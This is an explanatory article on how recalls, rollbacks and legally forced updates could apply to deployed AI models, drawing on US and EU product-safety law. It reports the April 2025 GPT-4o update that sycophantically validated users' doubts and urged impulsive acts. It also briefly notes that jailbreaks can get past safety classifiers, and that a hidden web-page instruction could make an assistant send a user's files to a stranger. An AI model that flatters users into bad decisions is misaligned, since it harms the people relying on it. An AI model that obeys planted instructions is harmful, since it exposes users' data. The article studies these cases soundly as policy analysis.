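# Mandatory recalls and forced updates for deployed AI models

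## What it means to recall or update an AI model

In a recall, a maker repairs, replaces, refunds, takes back or disables a product that people already have, either voluntarily or because an authority orders it to. Cars, medical devices and toys have had recall rules for decades. AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have far fewer such rules, though they can also go wrong after release. A model may start to flatter users into bad decisions, help with a cyberattack, or lose a skill it had the week before. Someone then has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to act on, who may demand action, and what "taking back" could mean for a model that most users never had a copy of.

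The problem became practical on June 12, 2026, when the American developer Anthropic disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a US government directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

### The vocabulary

Regulators define "recall" more or less broadly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), on consumer product safety, defines it as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also includes corrections, which are repairs or other changes that leave the product where it is. Under *Title 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a firm recalls a product when it removes or corrects it over a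 violation for which the FDA would otherwise take legal action. The broader definition suits software better, since there is seldom anything to send back, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act likewise counts disabling an AI system as a recall.

Withdrawal, in the European sense, means stopping further supply without reaching the copies already in use. (The FDA's "market withdrawal" is something else: a removal or correction over a minor violation, or over none at all.)

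A French order about the iPhone 12 combined most of these measures. ANFR, which regulates radio equipment in France, had the phone tested in a laboratory and found that the body absorbed its radio energy at 5.74 watts per kilogram when the phone was held in the hand or carried in a trouser pocket. The limit is 4. *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023) announced the agency's order, which told Apple to keep unsold phones off the market (a withdrawal) and to bring phones already in use within the limit (a correction). If Apple did not correct the phones in use, it would have to recall them. Apple wrote a software patch, and *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* announced that ANFR had approved it and lifted the sales ban. The withdrawal was therefore also a suspension, which is a temporary stop that the authority may later lift.

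Apple never accepted that the phone had a fault. In August 2025 the European Commission sided with the French agency, and Apple extended the change to the whole EU. According to Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing*, the patch may slightly weaken performance where the mobile signal is low, because the phone no longer raises its transmitting power when it lies on a table. Apple delivered the change in general releases of the phone's operating system. In a forced update like this one, the maker installs a change because a law or an authority requires it, whether or not the user agrees, and the user may be slightly worse off.

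AI models have near equivalents. An example of withdrawal is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic retired on April 20, 2026 from its own API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how developers disclose changes to models in use, found that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock kept listing the model until September 10, 143 days later. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the obvious example of a suspension. It was also a recall in the wide sense, because it switched off models that people were already using.

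Developers already routinely do part of what a forced update would require. They often offer an alias, a fixed name that leads to whichever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases over nineteen months under the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Customers who used the alias were switched to each new release. If a regulator had ordered one of those changes, it would have been a forced update.

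The remaining option is rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. Airlines carried out a large rollback in November 2025. On October 30, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue 1230 had pitched down without a command, and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, attributed the danger to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" in an onboard computer. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the computer with L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight after November 29, a requirement that EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) later restated. The trade news service ch-aviation (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. The work took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, but older ones needed new hardware.

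No regulator ordered the best-documented AI rollback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The update had reached all users by Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

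Recovering from a faulty update can take more than restoring the old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper about AI systems that act on their own and revise themselves, lists what a complete recovery may need: the earlier configuration, compatible tool versions, the old routing settings, and sometimes a restored copy of the system's memory. If the faulty version has written to outside systems, somebody may have to reverse those entries one by one, and some of its effects are irreversible.

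### The parts of a deployed model

"The model," as people use the term, usually consists of several layers. The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Abraham and Bucknall divide changes after release into a model layer, a system layer around it, and a surface layer, which covers differences such as that between a chatbot and the API.

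| Part | What it does | How its operator changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, from which the model computes its answers | Further training, or a swap for another saved version |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's request | Editing the text |
| Safety classifiers | Smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous | Moving the threshold for blocking, or installing a new classifier |
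| Tools and retrieval | Web search, code execution, document stores | Switching them on or off, or limiting what they reach |
| Routing and settings | Which version handles a request, and how much computing it may spend | Changing the configuration |
| Serving software | The code that runs the weights on hardware and handles the conversation | An ordinary software fix |

Only changes to the weights can require retraining the model itself, and some of those changes don't. A rollback replaces one set of weights with another that already exists. Quantization changes the weights without any training by storing them at lower numerical precision, so that they take less memory.

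Changes outside the weights can alter a model's behaviour a good deal. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug in a feature meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic removed it after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Serving software had caused similar trouble in August and early September 2025, when three separate infrastructure bugs degraded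 Claude's answers, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Retraining is slower and harder to predict. OpenAI says its usual process for GPT-4o starts with training the model on ideal responses. Developers then have the model write answers, score them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, they combined to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

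A company under a deadline will probably first change the system prompt or add a classifier. Neither fix changes the model's weights, so the model can still write a dangerous answer that the classifier blocks. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, may bring that answer out again.

The layers also make it unclear what an order against "the model" would cover. The Commission currently treats every version that one developer derives from the same large initial training run as the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. An order using that definition might cover several products, while one that named a single version might miss the classifier that caused the problem.

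### Who holds the copies

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it through an app or an API. Because users hold no copy of the model, whoever runs the servers can restrict or withdraw access to it without their help. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, lists slowing a customer's access, suspending that customer, retiring a version and shutting down the whole platform, as well as rollback. It found four vendors that offer some of these controls.

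Hosting also blurs the distinction between withdrawal and recall. When a shop stops selling a kettle, customers can keep using the ones they bought, but when the only supplier of a hosted model stops supplying it, use stops too. The distinction still matters when a model has several hosts, as with Claude 3 Haiku, which stayed available on Bedrock for an extra 143 days. Hosts can also run the same model differently, so a fix at one may not change the service at another. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

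Recalls and updates are more complicated when the model is part of another company's product. For example, a law firm's document assistant might send each question to a hosted model. The developer or cloud host still holds the weights and can change or retire them, while the company behind the assistant writes its system prompt, connects its tools and chooses which version of the model to call. Neither company can repair the whole product alone. The Claude Code problems occurred entirely in the product while the API worked normally, but that case was simpler because one company owned both.

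The product company may also have pinned a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model, so that its software does not suddenly behave differently. Five of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined documented a way to do this. Pinning protects the company from bad updates, but if the defect is in the snapshot's weights, the company keeps the defect until it moves to another version or the host retires the old one.

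A developer loses control over copies of a model once others download its weights. On its help pages, OpenAI invites people to download its open-weight gpt-oss models, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them (train them further for their own purposes). Each downloader has a complete copy and can alter any part of it. In the gpt-oss model card, which describes the models and their risks, OpenAI acknowledges that after release it cannot add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrain the models to do harm. The weights also come without the protections around OpenAI's hosted models, and OpenAI warns businesses in the card that they may have to build their own.

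Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. Together AI and Groq, for example, host gpt-oss for their customers. An authority could order these companies to stop, but that wouldn't affect copies on people's own computers. Responsibility can also shift to a company that modifies a general-purpose model, but in the Commission's view the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and most private modifications use far less.

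### Where the comparison with a car breaks down

A traditional car recall depends on each owner bringing their car to a workshop. A company can change a hosted model for every user at once, or within a day or so if it staggers the release. This speed is a major advantage in a recall, but it also spreads faults quickly. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and that version took about as long to reach them as the rollback did.

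Models are also probabilistic, so the same request can produce a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. ANFR could measure a phone against a limit of 4 watts per kilogram. A fault in a model more often shows up as a number of bad answers per thousand requests, and a small rise is easy to mistake for chance. Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Code, when the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this only reduces the variation within one snapshot and cannot guarantee that the same snapshot will be there tomorrow.

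The range of uses also complicates a recall. A brake has one job, but a general-purpose model may be drafting contracts, tutoring children and writing software for different users at the same time. OpenAI said of the GPT-4o affair that "a single default can't capture every preference". In a recall, the problem goes beyond preference, because a change that makes the model safer for one group can make it worse at another group's work. Anthropic's word limits, which were meant to make responses less wordy, made the model worse at coding.

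An ordered recall of a model, like any other recall, begins when someone finds a defect and shows that it is not just a chance failure. An authority then needs legal power over the company and must choose a remedy, from a new line in the system prompt to a complete shutdown. The developer, the host or the product company carries out the order. Testers check that the fix works and has broken nothing else. Finally, someone must verify compliance on servers that outsiders cannot see into and, if the weights were downloaded, across an unknown number of copies.

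## How recalls work for vehicles, medical devices and consumer goods

The United States has separate recall laws for vehicles, medical devices and household goods, each run by a different agency. Under all three, a company that finds a fault generally reports it to the agency, fixes the product or takes it back, and sends progress reports. The laws differ on points that would matter for an AI model, such as what triggers the reporting deadline, whether the company can argue its case before an order takes effect, and who chooses the remedy.

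### Vehicles

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act lets the Secretary of Transportation order a recall, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) carries out that authority. Manufacturers usually act before a recall is ordered. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30118, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides "in good faith" that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA, the owners and the dealers.

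After that decision, the manufacturer has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), a letter from NHTSA to the truck maker International Harvester, addressed a request to extend the limit to 15 days, but the limit is still five. Because the five days start when the company makes its decision, a company that decides slowly has longer before it must report.

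If the manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can order a recall itself. It first makes an initial decision based on testing, inspection or other research, sends the manufacturer the supporting information and publishes a notice. The manufacturer may then argue that there is no defect or that it doesn't affect safety, and other interested parties may comment. The agency can make a final decision only after this step. If it finds a safety defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court, but under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, the government may require it to tell owners about the finding and the lawsuit while the case is pending.

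The manufacturer chooses the remedy and provides it for free. Under *49 USC 30120*, it can repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price less an allowance for depreciation. The letter to owners must describe the defect and the risk, explain how and when to get the remedy, and tell them how to complain if they don't receive it. The manufacturer then reports to NHTSA every quarter for two years and annually for three more. If too few vehicles come in for repair, NHTSA can order further rounds of letters.

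### Tesla's rolling stop

In 2022 Tesla used this procedure to remove a software function called "rolling stop", which it had released on October 20, 2020, to a limited group of drivers with early access to its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. The function let a car go through an intersection without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, if every road into the intersection had a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the defect report it filed with NHTSA, the car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be good enough, and no road into the intersection could have a speed limit above 30 miles per hour.

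The software worked as Tesla had designed it to, and the company knew of no related crashes, injuries or deaths. Tesla nevertheless accepted in the report that entering such an intersection without stopping completely may increase the risk of a collision.

Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function. On January 20 it decided, "voluntarily" by its own account, to recall 53,822 vehicles, and it filed the defect report five working days later, on January 27. The remedy was a wireless ("over-the-air") software update, which Tesla planned to start sending in early February. Software version 2021.44.30.15 and all later versions disabled the function. The owner letters went out on March 28, according to Justia's *Tesla Model X 2022*, so many owners probably had the fix weeks before the letter.

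Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Tesla could not tell its customers the same thing. In its owner letter, *Important Safety Recall*, the company said it had found a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety". It also asked owners whose cars still ran an older version to accept the pending update on the touchscreen. An owner who ignored the prompt would presumably have kept the rolling-stop feature, so the update was not fully forced.

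The five-day report would carry over to an AI model almost unchanged, because it depends on a decision inside the company, not on where the product is. But it may be too slow. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, so a report due five working days after the rollback began could have arrived nearly a week after it ended.

The ban on selling defective stock would affect hosted AI models differently from cars. In *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), its acknowledgment of the recall, NHTSA reminded Tesla that it could not sell an affected vehicle until it had fixed the defect. This holds up unsold cars, but existing owners keep driving theirs. For a hosted model, the same rule could mean shutting the model down from the day the defect is reported until the day it is fixed.

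Carmakers find the owners of recalled vehicles through state registration records. This step hardly applies to AI models. The developer of a hosted model can change it without finding anyone, and there is no register of who has downloaded a model's weights.

The Safety Act applies only to motor vehicles and their equipment, so it does not cover a chatbot on a phone or laptop. NHTSA listed the faulty component in the Tesla recall as software, so the Act does cover software in a car. It might also cover a hosted model that answers a driver through the dashboard, but the duty to recall would fall on the maker of the vehicle or equipment, which may not be the model's developer.

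### Medical devices

The FDA's rules for medical device recalls are in three parts of title 21 of the federal regulations. Part 7 gives guidance for voluntary recalls, Part 806 requires companies to report certain corrections and removals, and Part 810 lets the agency order a recall.

Under all of these regimes, a company can either correct a product or remove it. FDA's guide for manufacturers, *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, defines a removal as physically moving a device elsewhere for repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection. A correction is any of those actions done without moving the device, so almost anything a developer did to a hosted model would be a correction. Even deleting the weights from its own servers would count, since the list includes destruction.

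Whether a change to a medical device is a recall depends on the reason for it. A change that doesn't remedy a violation of the law may be an enhancement instead. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives examples of both. Revising the software that controls an infusion pump's display is an enhancement if the reason is that users want larger displays, but a recall if the reason is that the pump fails to display information as promised. If a maker says its blood test detects 95% of cases, raising the detection rate to 98% is an enhancement, but bringing it back to 95% after it has slipped to 90% is a recall.

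This distinction would be very useful for AI models because they change all the time. It would stop developers from passing off a safety repair as an ordinary improvement, and spare them a recall notice for every new version. But it only works if the developer has promised a level of performance to measure against. Makers of blood tests do this, but makers of general-purpose chatbots seldom promise any particular rate of good answers. This is part of the larger problem of deciding what counts as a defect.

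A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report to the FDA within 10 working days of starting, but it doesn't need the agency's approval to start. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes based on whether anyone has been hurt, who is most at risk, and how likely and serious the harm is. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the recalls in each class that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

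| Class | Hazard | Recalls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 (9%) | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 (88%) | Artificial joints in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation |
| III | Harm is unlikely | 116 (3%) | Breathing equipment with the wrong expiry date on the packaging |

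The class affects how much attention a recall gets. Under Part 806, companies have to keep a record of a Class III action but do not have to report it. The classes could carry over to AI models fairly easily, because they grade harm regardless of how the product works. But they grade only harm to health, so a model that leaked private documents or helped with a cyberattack would need a different scale.

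Each recall also has a strategy, which sets out how far down the distribution chain it goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how many recipients the company will check on, from all of them (Level A) to none (Level E). The company sends status reports, generally every two to four weeks. The FDA terminates the recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts. GAO found that the Class I recalls the FDA had terminated took a median of 610 business days.

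Part 810, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority*, covers the rare case in which the company won't act. If the FDA finds, after giving the company a chance to consult, a "reasonable probability" (defined in Part 810 as more likely than not) that the device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distribution at once and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using the device. Any hearing comes after the order, ordinarily within 10 working days, and the FDA must decide within 15 working days of the hearing whether to confirm, change or cancel the order, or expand it into a recall. If the company doesn't request a review, the FDA must expand the order into a recall within 15 working days of issuing it.

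Of the American procedures, the FDA's Part 810 procedure for medical devices suits a hosted model best. The developer can stop the service within hours and restart it just as quickly if it wins the hearing, though the interruption still harms its customers. Part 810 offers some protection against this kind of harm, because the FDA cannot recall a device from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it, unless an equivalent can replace it immediately. A regulator would have to make the same comparison for a model that a hospital or an emergency service depended on.

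Part 810 also bars the FDA from ordering a company to recall a device from individuals, though it can order the company to notify them. This limit makes sense when the device is in someone's home or body, but it would achieve little for a hosted model, because the order to stop distribution already ends everyone's use.

### A recall of one software copy

There is a direct precedent for treating a hosted service as a product under medical device recalls. Philips and its subsidiary Braemar ran the Monitoring Service Application, software that processed heart recordings from a wearable monitor and routed worrying events to technicians for review. From July 2022 to July 2024, a problem with one step in the analysis kept technicians from seeing some events, including some that should have gone straight to the patient's doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reported 109 injuries and two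 deaths related to the problem, and the agency put the recall in Class I.

The official form was clearly not designed for recalling a software service. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists the quantity in commerce as about 130,000, with 41,282 customers and "1 software copy used". Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* noted that customers had no hardware to return and no update to install. Philips wrote to customers on December 18, 2024, and offered to reprocess the old recordings. Doctors could log in to a website, choose all, some or none of their patients, and get a report of anything new. Philips left it to the doctors to tell their patients.

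Developers who roll back or patch a model generally do nothing about the bad advice or faulty code the old version already gave users. The Philips recall also dealt with earlier results, which was possible only because the company still had the recordings. An AI developer could rerun old requests only if it had kept them, and many customers would not want it to.

The FDA excludes "stock recovery" from recalls. In its 2014 guidance, it applied that term to changes to a device that "has not left the direct control of the manufacturer", but the full definition also requires that no part of the affected batch has gone out for sale or use. The first condition alone might exempt every hosted model, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Philips service did not meet the second, because thousands of doctors were using it.

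The FDA can therefore regulate hosted software as a medical device, but only if its maker intends it for medical purposes, and most chatbots' makers don't. A heart-monitoring service is a device, for example, but a chatbot that people happen to ask about their hearts generally isn't. In *From bans to recalls*, a policy brief about AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance), Bernstein (2026) argues that regulators should look at a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intent, which would require a change in the law.

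### Consumer goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (*Substantial product hazards* in title 15 of the U.S. Code), which covers toys, furniture, appliances and most other household products. A substantial product hazard is a defect, or a breach of a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. For a defect, the Commission considers its pattern, the number of defective products on the market and the severity of the risk.

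A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must report "immediately" when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect which could create such a hazard. The Commission's reporting rule defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days.

The reporting trigger for consumer goods is stricter than the one for cars. A carmaker's five days start when it decides that it has a safety defect, whereas a toaster maker must report once it has the evidence, whatever it has decided. The consumer rule seems better for AI models, because a developer can see complaints and test results from millions of conversations long before anyone in the company is ready to call the problem a defect. The duty on retailers would also suit cloud companies that host other developers' models. However,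 a developer that reported every pattern of bad answers within 24 hours would send the agency more reports than it could handle.

The Commission must usually offer a formal, trial-like hearing before it orders a recall, and consumers and consumer groups may also take part. If it finds a substantial product hazard, it can order the company to stop distribution, notify the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund its price. The company chose among these remedies until 2008, when Congress gave the choice to the Commission. The company must submit a plan for approval. If the plan doesn't work, the Commission can change it. If the company substantially fails to carry it out, the Commission can withdraw its approval, and the company may then no longer distribute the product. Section 15 has no formal closing step like the FDA's termination of a recall.

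The Commission can act faster in urgent cases. While the hearing is pending, it can ask a federal court for an injunction against further distribution. If the danger is imminent, it can go straight to court, and the court may order a recall under the U.S. Code section *Imminent hazards*.

Another provision from 2008 is well suited to software. When the Commission judges whether an approved plan is effective or appropriate, it must consider whether the repair "changes the intended functionality of the product". A patch that stops a model from giving dangerous chemistry advice by making it refuse chemistry homework would do poorly on that criterion. Refunds are harder to apply to AI models. They may suit paying subscribers, but many people use chatbots for free and have no purchase price to get back.

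Section 15 probably doesn't apply to a hosted chatbot. The Act defines a consumer product as an "article, or component part thereof" for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. A talking toy is an article, and the Commission could treat the model behind its voice as part of what makes the toy dangerous. A court would have to stretch the word "article" to cover a chatbot on a website. Models that businesses use through an API are even less likely to be covered, because they are not for consumers.

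The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, has a similar structure. A manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and inform consumers and the authorities. If the manufacturer doesn't act, national authorities can order a recall. Consumers normally get a choice of at least two remedies out of repair, replacement and refund. The regulation covers any "item" for consumers, including one supplied as part of a service, which again fits the toy better than the chatbot. It also bans wording in recall notices that makes the risk sound smaller, and lists "voluntary" as an example.

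### Why most recalls are voluntary

The European drafters had a point, because "voluntary" can mislead. In American practice it means that the company decided to recall the product, but the company still has obligations afterwards. Tesla volunteered a recall on January 20, 2022, and NHTSA's letter of January 31 required it to show the agency a draft of the owner letter, send it copies of every notice to dealers and owners, and file eight quarterly reports. No recall statute set comparable terms for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, so OpenAI decided for itself what to tell the public and when.

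The FDA rarely orders device recalls. Of the 3,934 device recalls that GAO examined, the FDA ordered none. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 3,788 of them, the FDA pointed it out in 145, and one followed a formal FDA request. The agency has used its power to order a device recall only four times since Congress granted it in 1990, most recently in 1992. Those orders covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

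One reason is that an order is slow and expensive for both sides. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises Congress, the CPSC generally needs to hold a hearing before it can issue an order, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. So the CPSC usually tries to negotiate first. The company also has reason to settle, because a public fight over whether its product is dangerous does it little good even if it wins.

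Bernstein argues that the power to compel "lies in its existence", and that companies test more carefully because they know the agency could act. The GAO figures are consistent with this but can't prove it, because companies also recall products for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, and nobody can count the recalls that would have happened without the FDA's power. The timing of two recalls is more telling, though two cases are not many. In both, the company acted soon after the regulator pressed it. Tesla had offered the rolling stop for 15 months when it decided to recall it, the day after its second meeting with NHTSA. In the one recall that the FDA formally requested, the agency had sent the manufacturer a warning letter in November 2022 asking it to take unapproved diagnostic devices off the market. The FDA formally requested the recall in August 2023, and the manufacturer began it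 that same month.

Regulators have less control over a voluntary recall than over one they order. If the FDA orders a recall, it can change the company's recall strategy, and the company must follow the revised version. In a voluntary recall, FDA officials told GAO, the agency can only recommend changes, so a company that volunteers early largely designs its own recall. If that recall goes badly, the FDA can warn the public, formally request or order a recall, or go to court.

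Bernstein also argues that a company acting alone to make its companion bot less addictive loses users to its rivals, and that a recall power covering all of them would remove this disadvantage. The argument is convincing for features that users enjoy and that harm them slowly, but weaker for faults that users hate. Anthropic didn't need a regulator to make it repair Claude Code in April 2026, because its customers were already complaining.

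## Legal duties to update software after sale

Besides providing for recalls of faulty products, European law requires many companies to keep fixing their software for years after the sale, even if no authority has ordered them to. The United States has no general law of this kind, but the FDA lets makers of medical AI get future changes approved in advance. This helps when a company has a duty to update a product but the update would change it so much that it needs new approval.

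| Law | What the company must do | For how long | Who pays | Can the user refuse? | AI models it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Fix security flaws | The expected time in use, normally at least five years | The maker | Yes | Models in installed software, including servers that the maker built for it |
| Product Liability Directive | Pay for harm caused by a missing safety update | Claims normally lapse after 10 years | The maker, if it is liable | Yes, but the maker is then usually not liable | Hosted models and models inside products |
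| Digital Content Directive | Supply updates that keep the product up to standard | The length of the subscription, or as long as a consumer can reasonably expect | The seller | Yes, but the consumer may lose the right to complain | Consumer apps and hosted chatbots |
| UN Regulation 156 | Follow a safe procedure for any update it sends | As long as it sends updates | No rule | It requires notice to the user, not consent | Models built into vehicles |

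### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The maker must deal with vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) throughout a "support period". The maker sets this period, which must match how long people are likely to use the product. It must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, and the maker must tell buyers the month and year it ends.

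For AI models, the exception may matter more than the five-year rule. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API about two years after releasing it, and a developer could argue that two years is a normal lifespan for a model. The Act's preamble also says that some subscription software goes out of use as soon as the subscription ends.

The maker must provide security updates for free and keep each one available for at least 10 years. Where technically feasible, it must also supply them separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without accepting other changes. An AI developer could supply a new safety classifier or a corrected system prompt this way. Separating out a fix made by retraining would be much harder, because retraining can change many behaviours at once.

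Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically, but Annex I of the European Union regulation requires "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and a way to postpone updates. These updates are therefore not strictly forced, though a user can hardly opt out of a change on the maker's own servers. The rules on automatic updates do not apply to components meant for use in other products, or to professional networks where a sudden update could disrupt operations.

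The maker may limit its fixes to the latest version if users can move to it for free and without extra costs for hardware or software. The Commission's final guidance of July 27, 2026, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, limits "additional costs" to burdens beyond those of a normal software update, such as buying new hardware. A company that had to retest its prompts on a new model would probably bear that cost itself. But if the new model needed a bigger graphics card, the developer would have to keep patching the old model.

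Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027. The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and also cover products sold before that date. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must give an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The warning goes to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

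The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the maker a reasonable degree of certainty that a vulnerability is being exploited. This leaves less room for delay than the American vehicle rule, where the period starts with the carmaker's own decision. One weakness is that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when the maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The duty also excludes flaws that researchers find in good faith, so a university team's discovery of a jailbreak would not trigger it.

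The European Commission's timeline still has the Cyber Resilience Act applying in full from December 2027. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the drafters of supporting technical standards two more months, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reported no change to the dates in the Act itself.

### Which AI models the Act reaches

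Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends partly on how people reach it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the final guidance, an app downloaded to a phone is a product, while a web application opened only in a browser generally is not. But the Act also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the maker designed the remote software or had it built. If a chatbot developer offers a phone app, the developer's own hosted model would therefore be covered. The same model used in a browser would not be covered unless it also supported another product. The developer would presumably fix the app and browser versions at once, since they run on the same servers.

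A company that builds its app on someone else's hosted model has different duties. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (draft, March 2026) treats a ready-made outside service like a component. The app's maker must assess the risks, check the supplier and add protections to its own product, but it isn't responsible for the supplier's software as if it had written it. So if a law firm installs a document assistant that uses a hosted model, the assistant's maker must keep the assistant secure even though it cannot repair the model.

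A downloaded file of weights alone may not count as software under the Act. The Act defines software as computer code, which the draft guidance describes as either instructions that a processor executes or source code that a programmer writes, whereas weights are numbers. An app that includes the weights does count, and its maker must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components.

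Duties to update may also not cover models released for free. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that free and open-source software is generally not "placed on the market" if its publisher charges nothing, though it can be if the publisher uses it to make money from other services. If a developer gives away a model to attract customers to its paid products, the model might or might not count as placed on the market. Anyone who builds a commercial product on the free model has clearer duties. They must fix vulnerabilities they find in it and share the fix with whoever maintains it.

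The Act also covers only cybersecurity. An AI assistant has a vulnerability in the ordinary sense if a hidden instruction on a web page can make it send a user's files to a stranger, but a tendency to flatter users is not a vulnerability, however much harm it does. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The preamble mentions "adversarial attacks" among the weaknesses that makers of high-risk AI systems should assess, but a user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice has not necessarily breached anyone's security.

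### Liability for a missing update

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires makers to pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. A product can be defective because it lacks a safety update, but the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue one.

Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the product is still within the maker's control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A hosted model remains within its developer's control. If the owner of installed software ignores an update the maker supplied, the maker is generally not liable for the result.

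The directive covers more AI than the Cyber Resilience Act does. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers, so a chatbot is covered whether someone opens it in an app or in a browser. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Whether a file of model weights is a product by itself remains untested.

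Only individuals can claim, and only for certain damage, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. A company whose chatbot wrote faulty invoices would have to rely on its contract. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so developers could argue that a bad answer is only information. Claimants will presumably reply that the software that produced it was defective, and the courts will have to decide.

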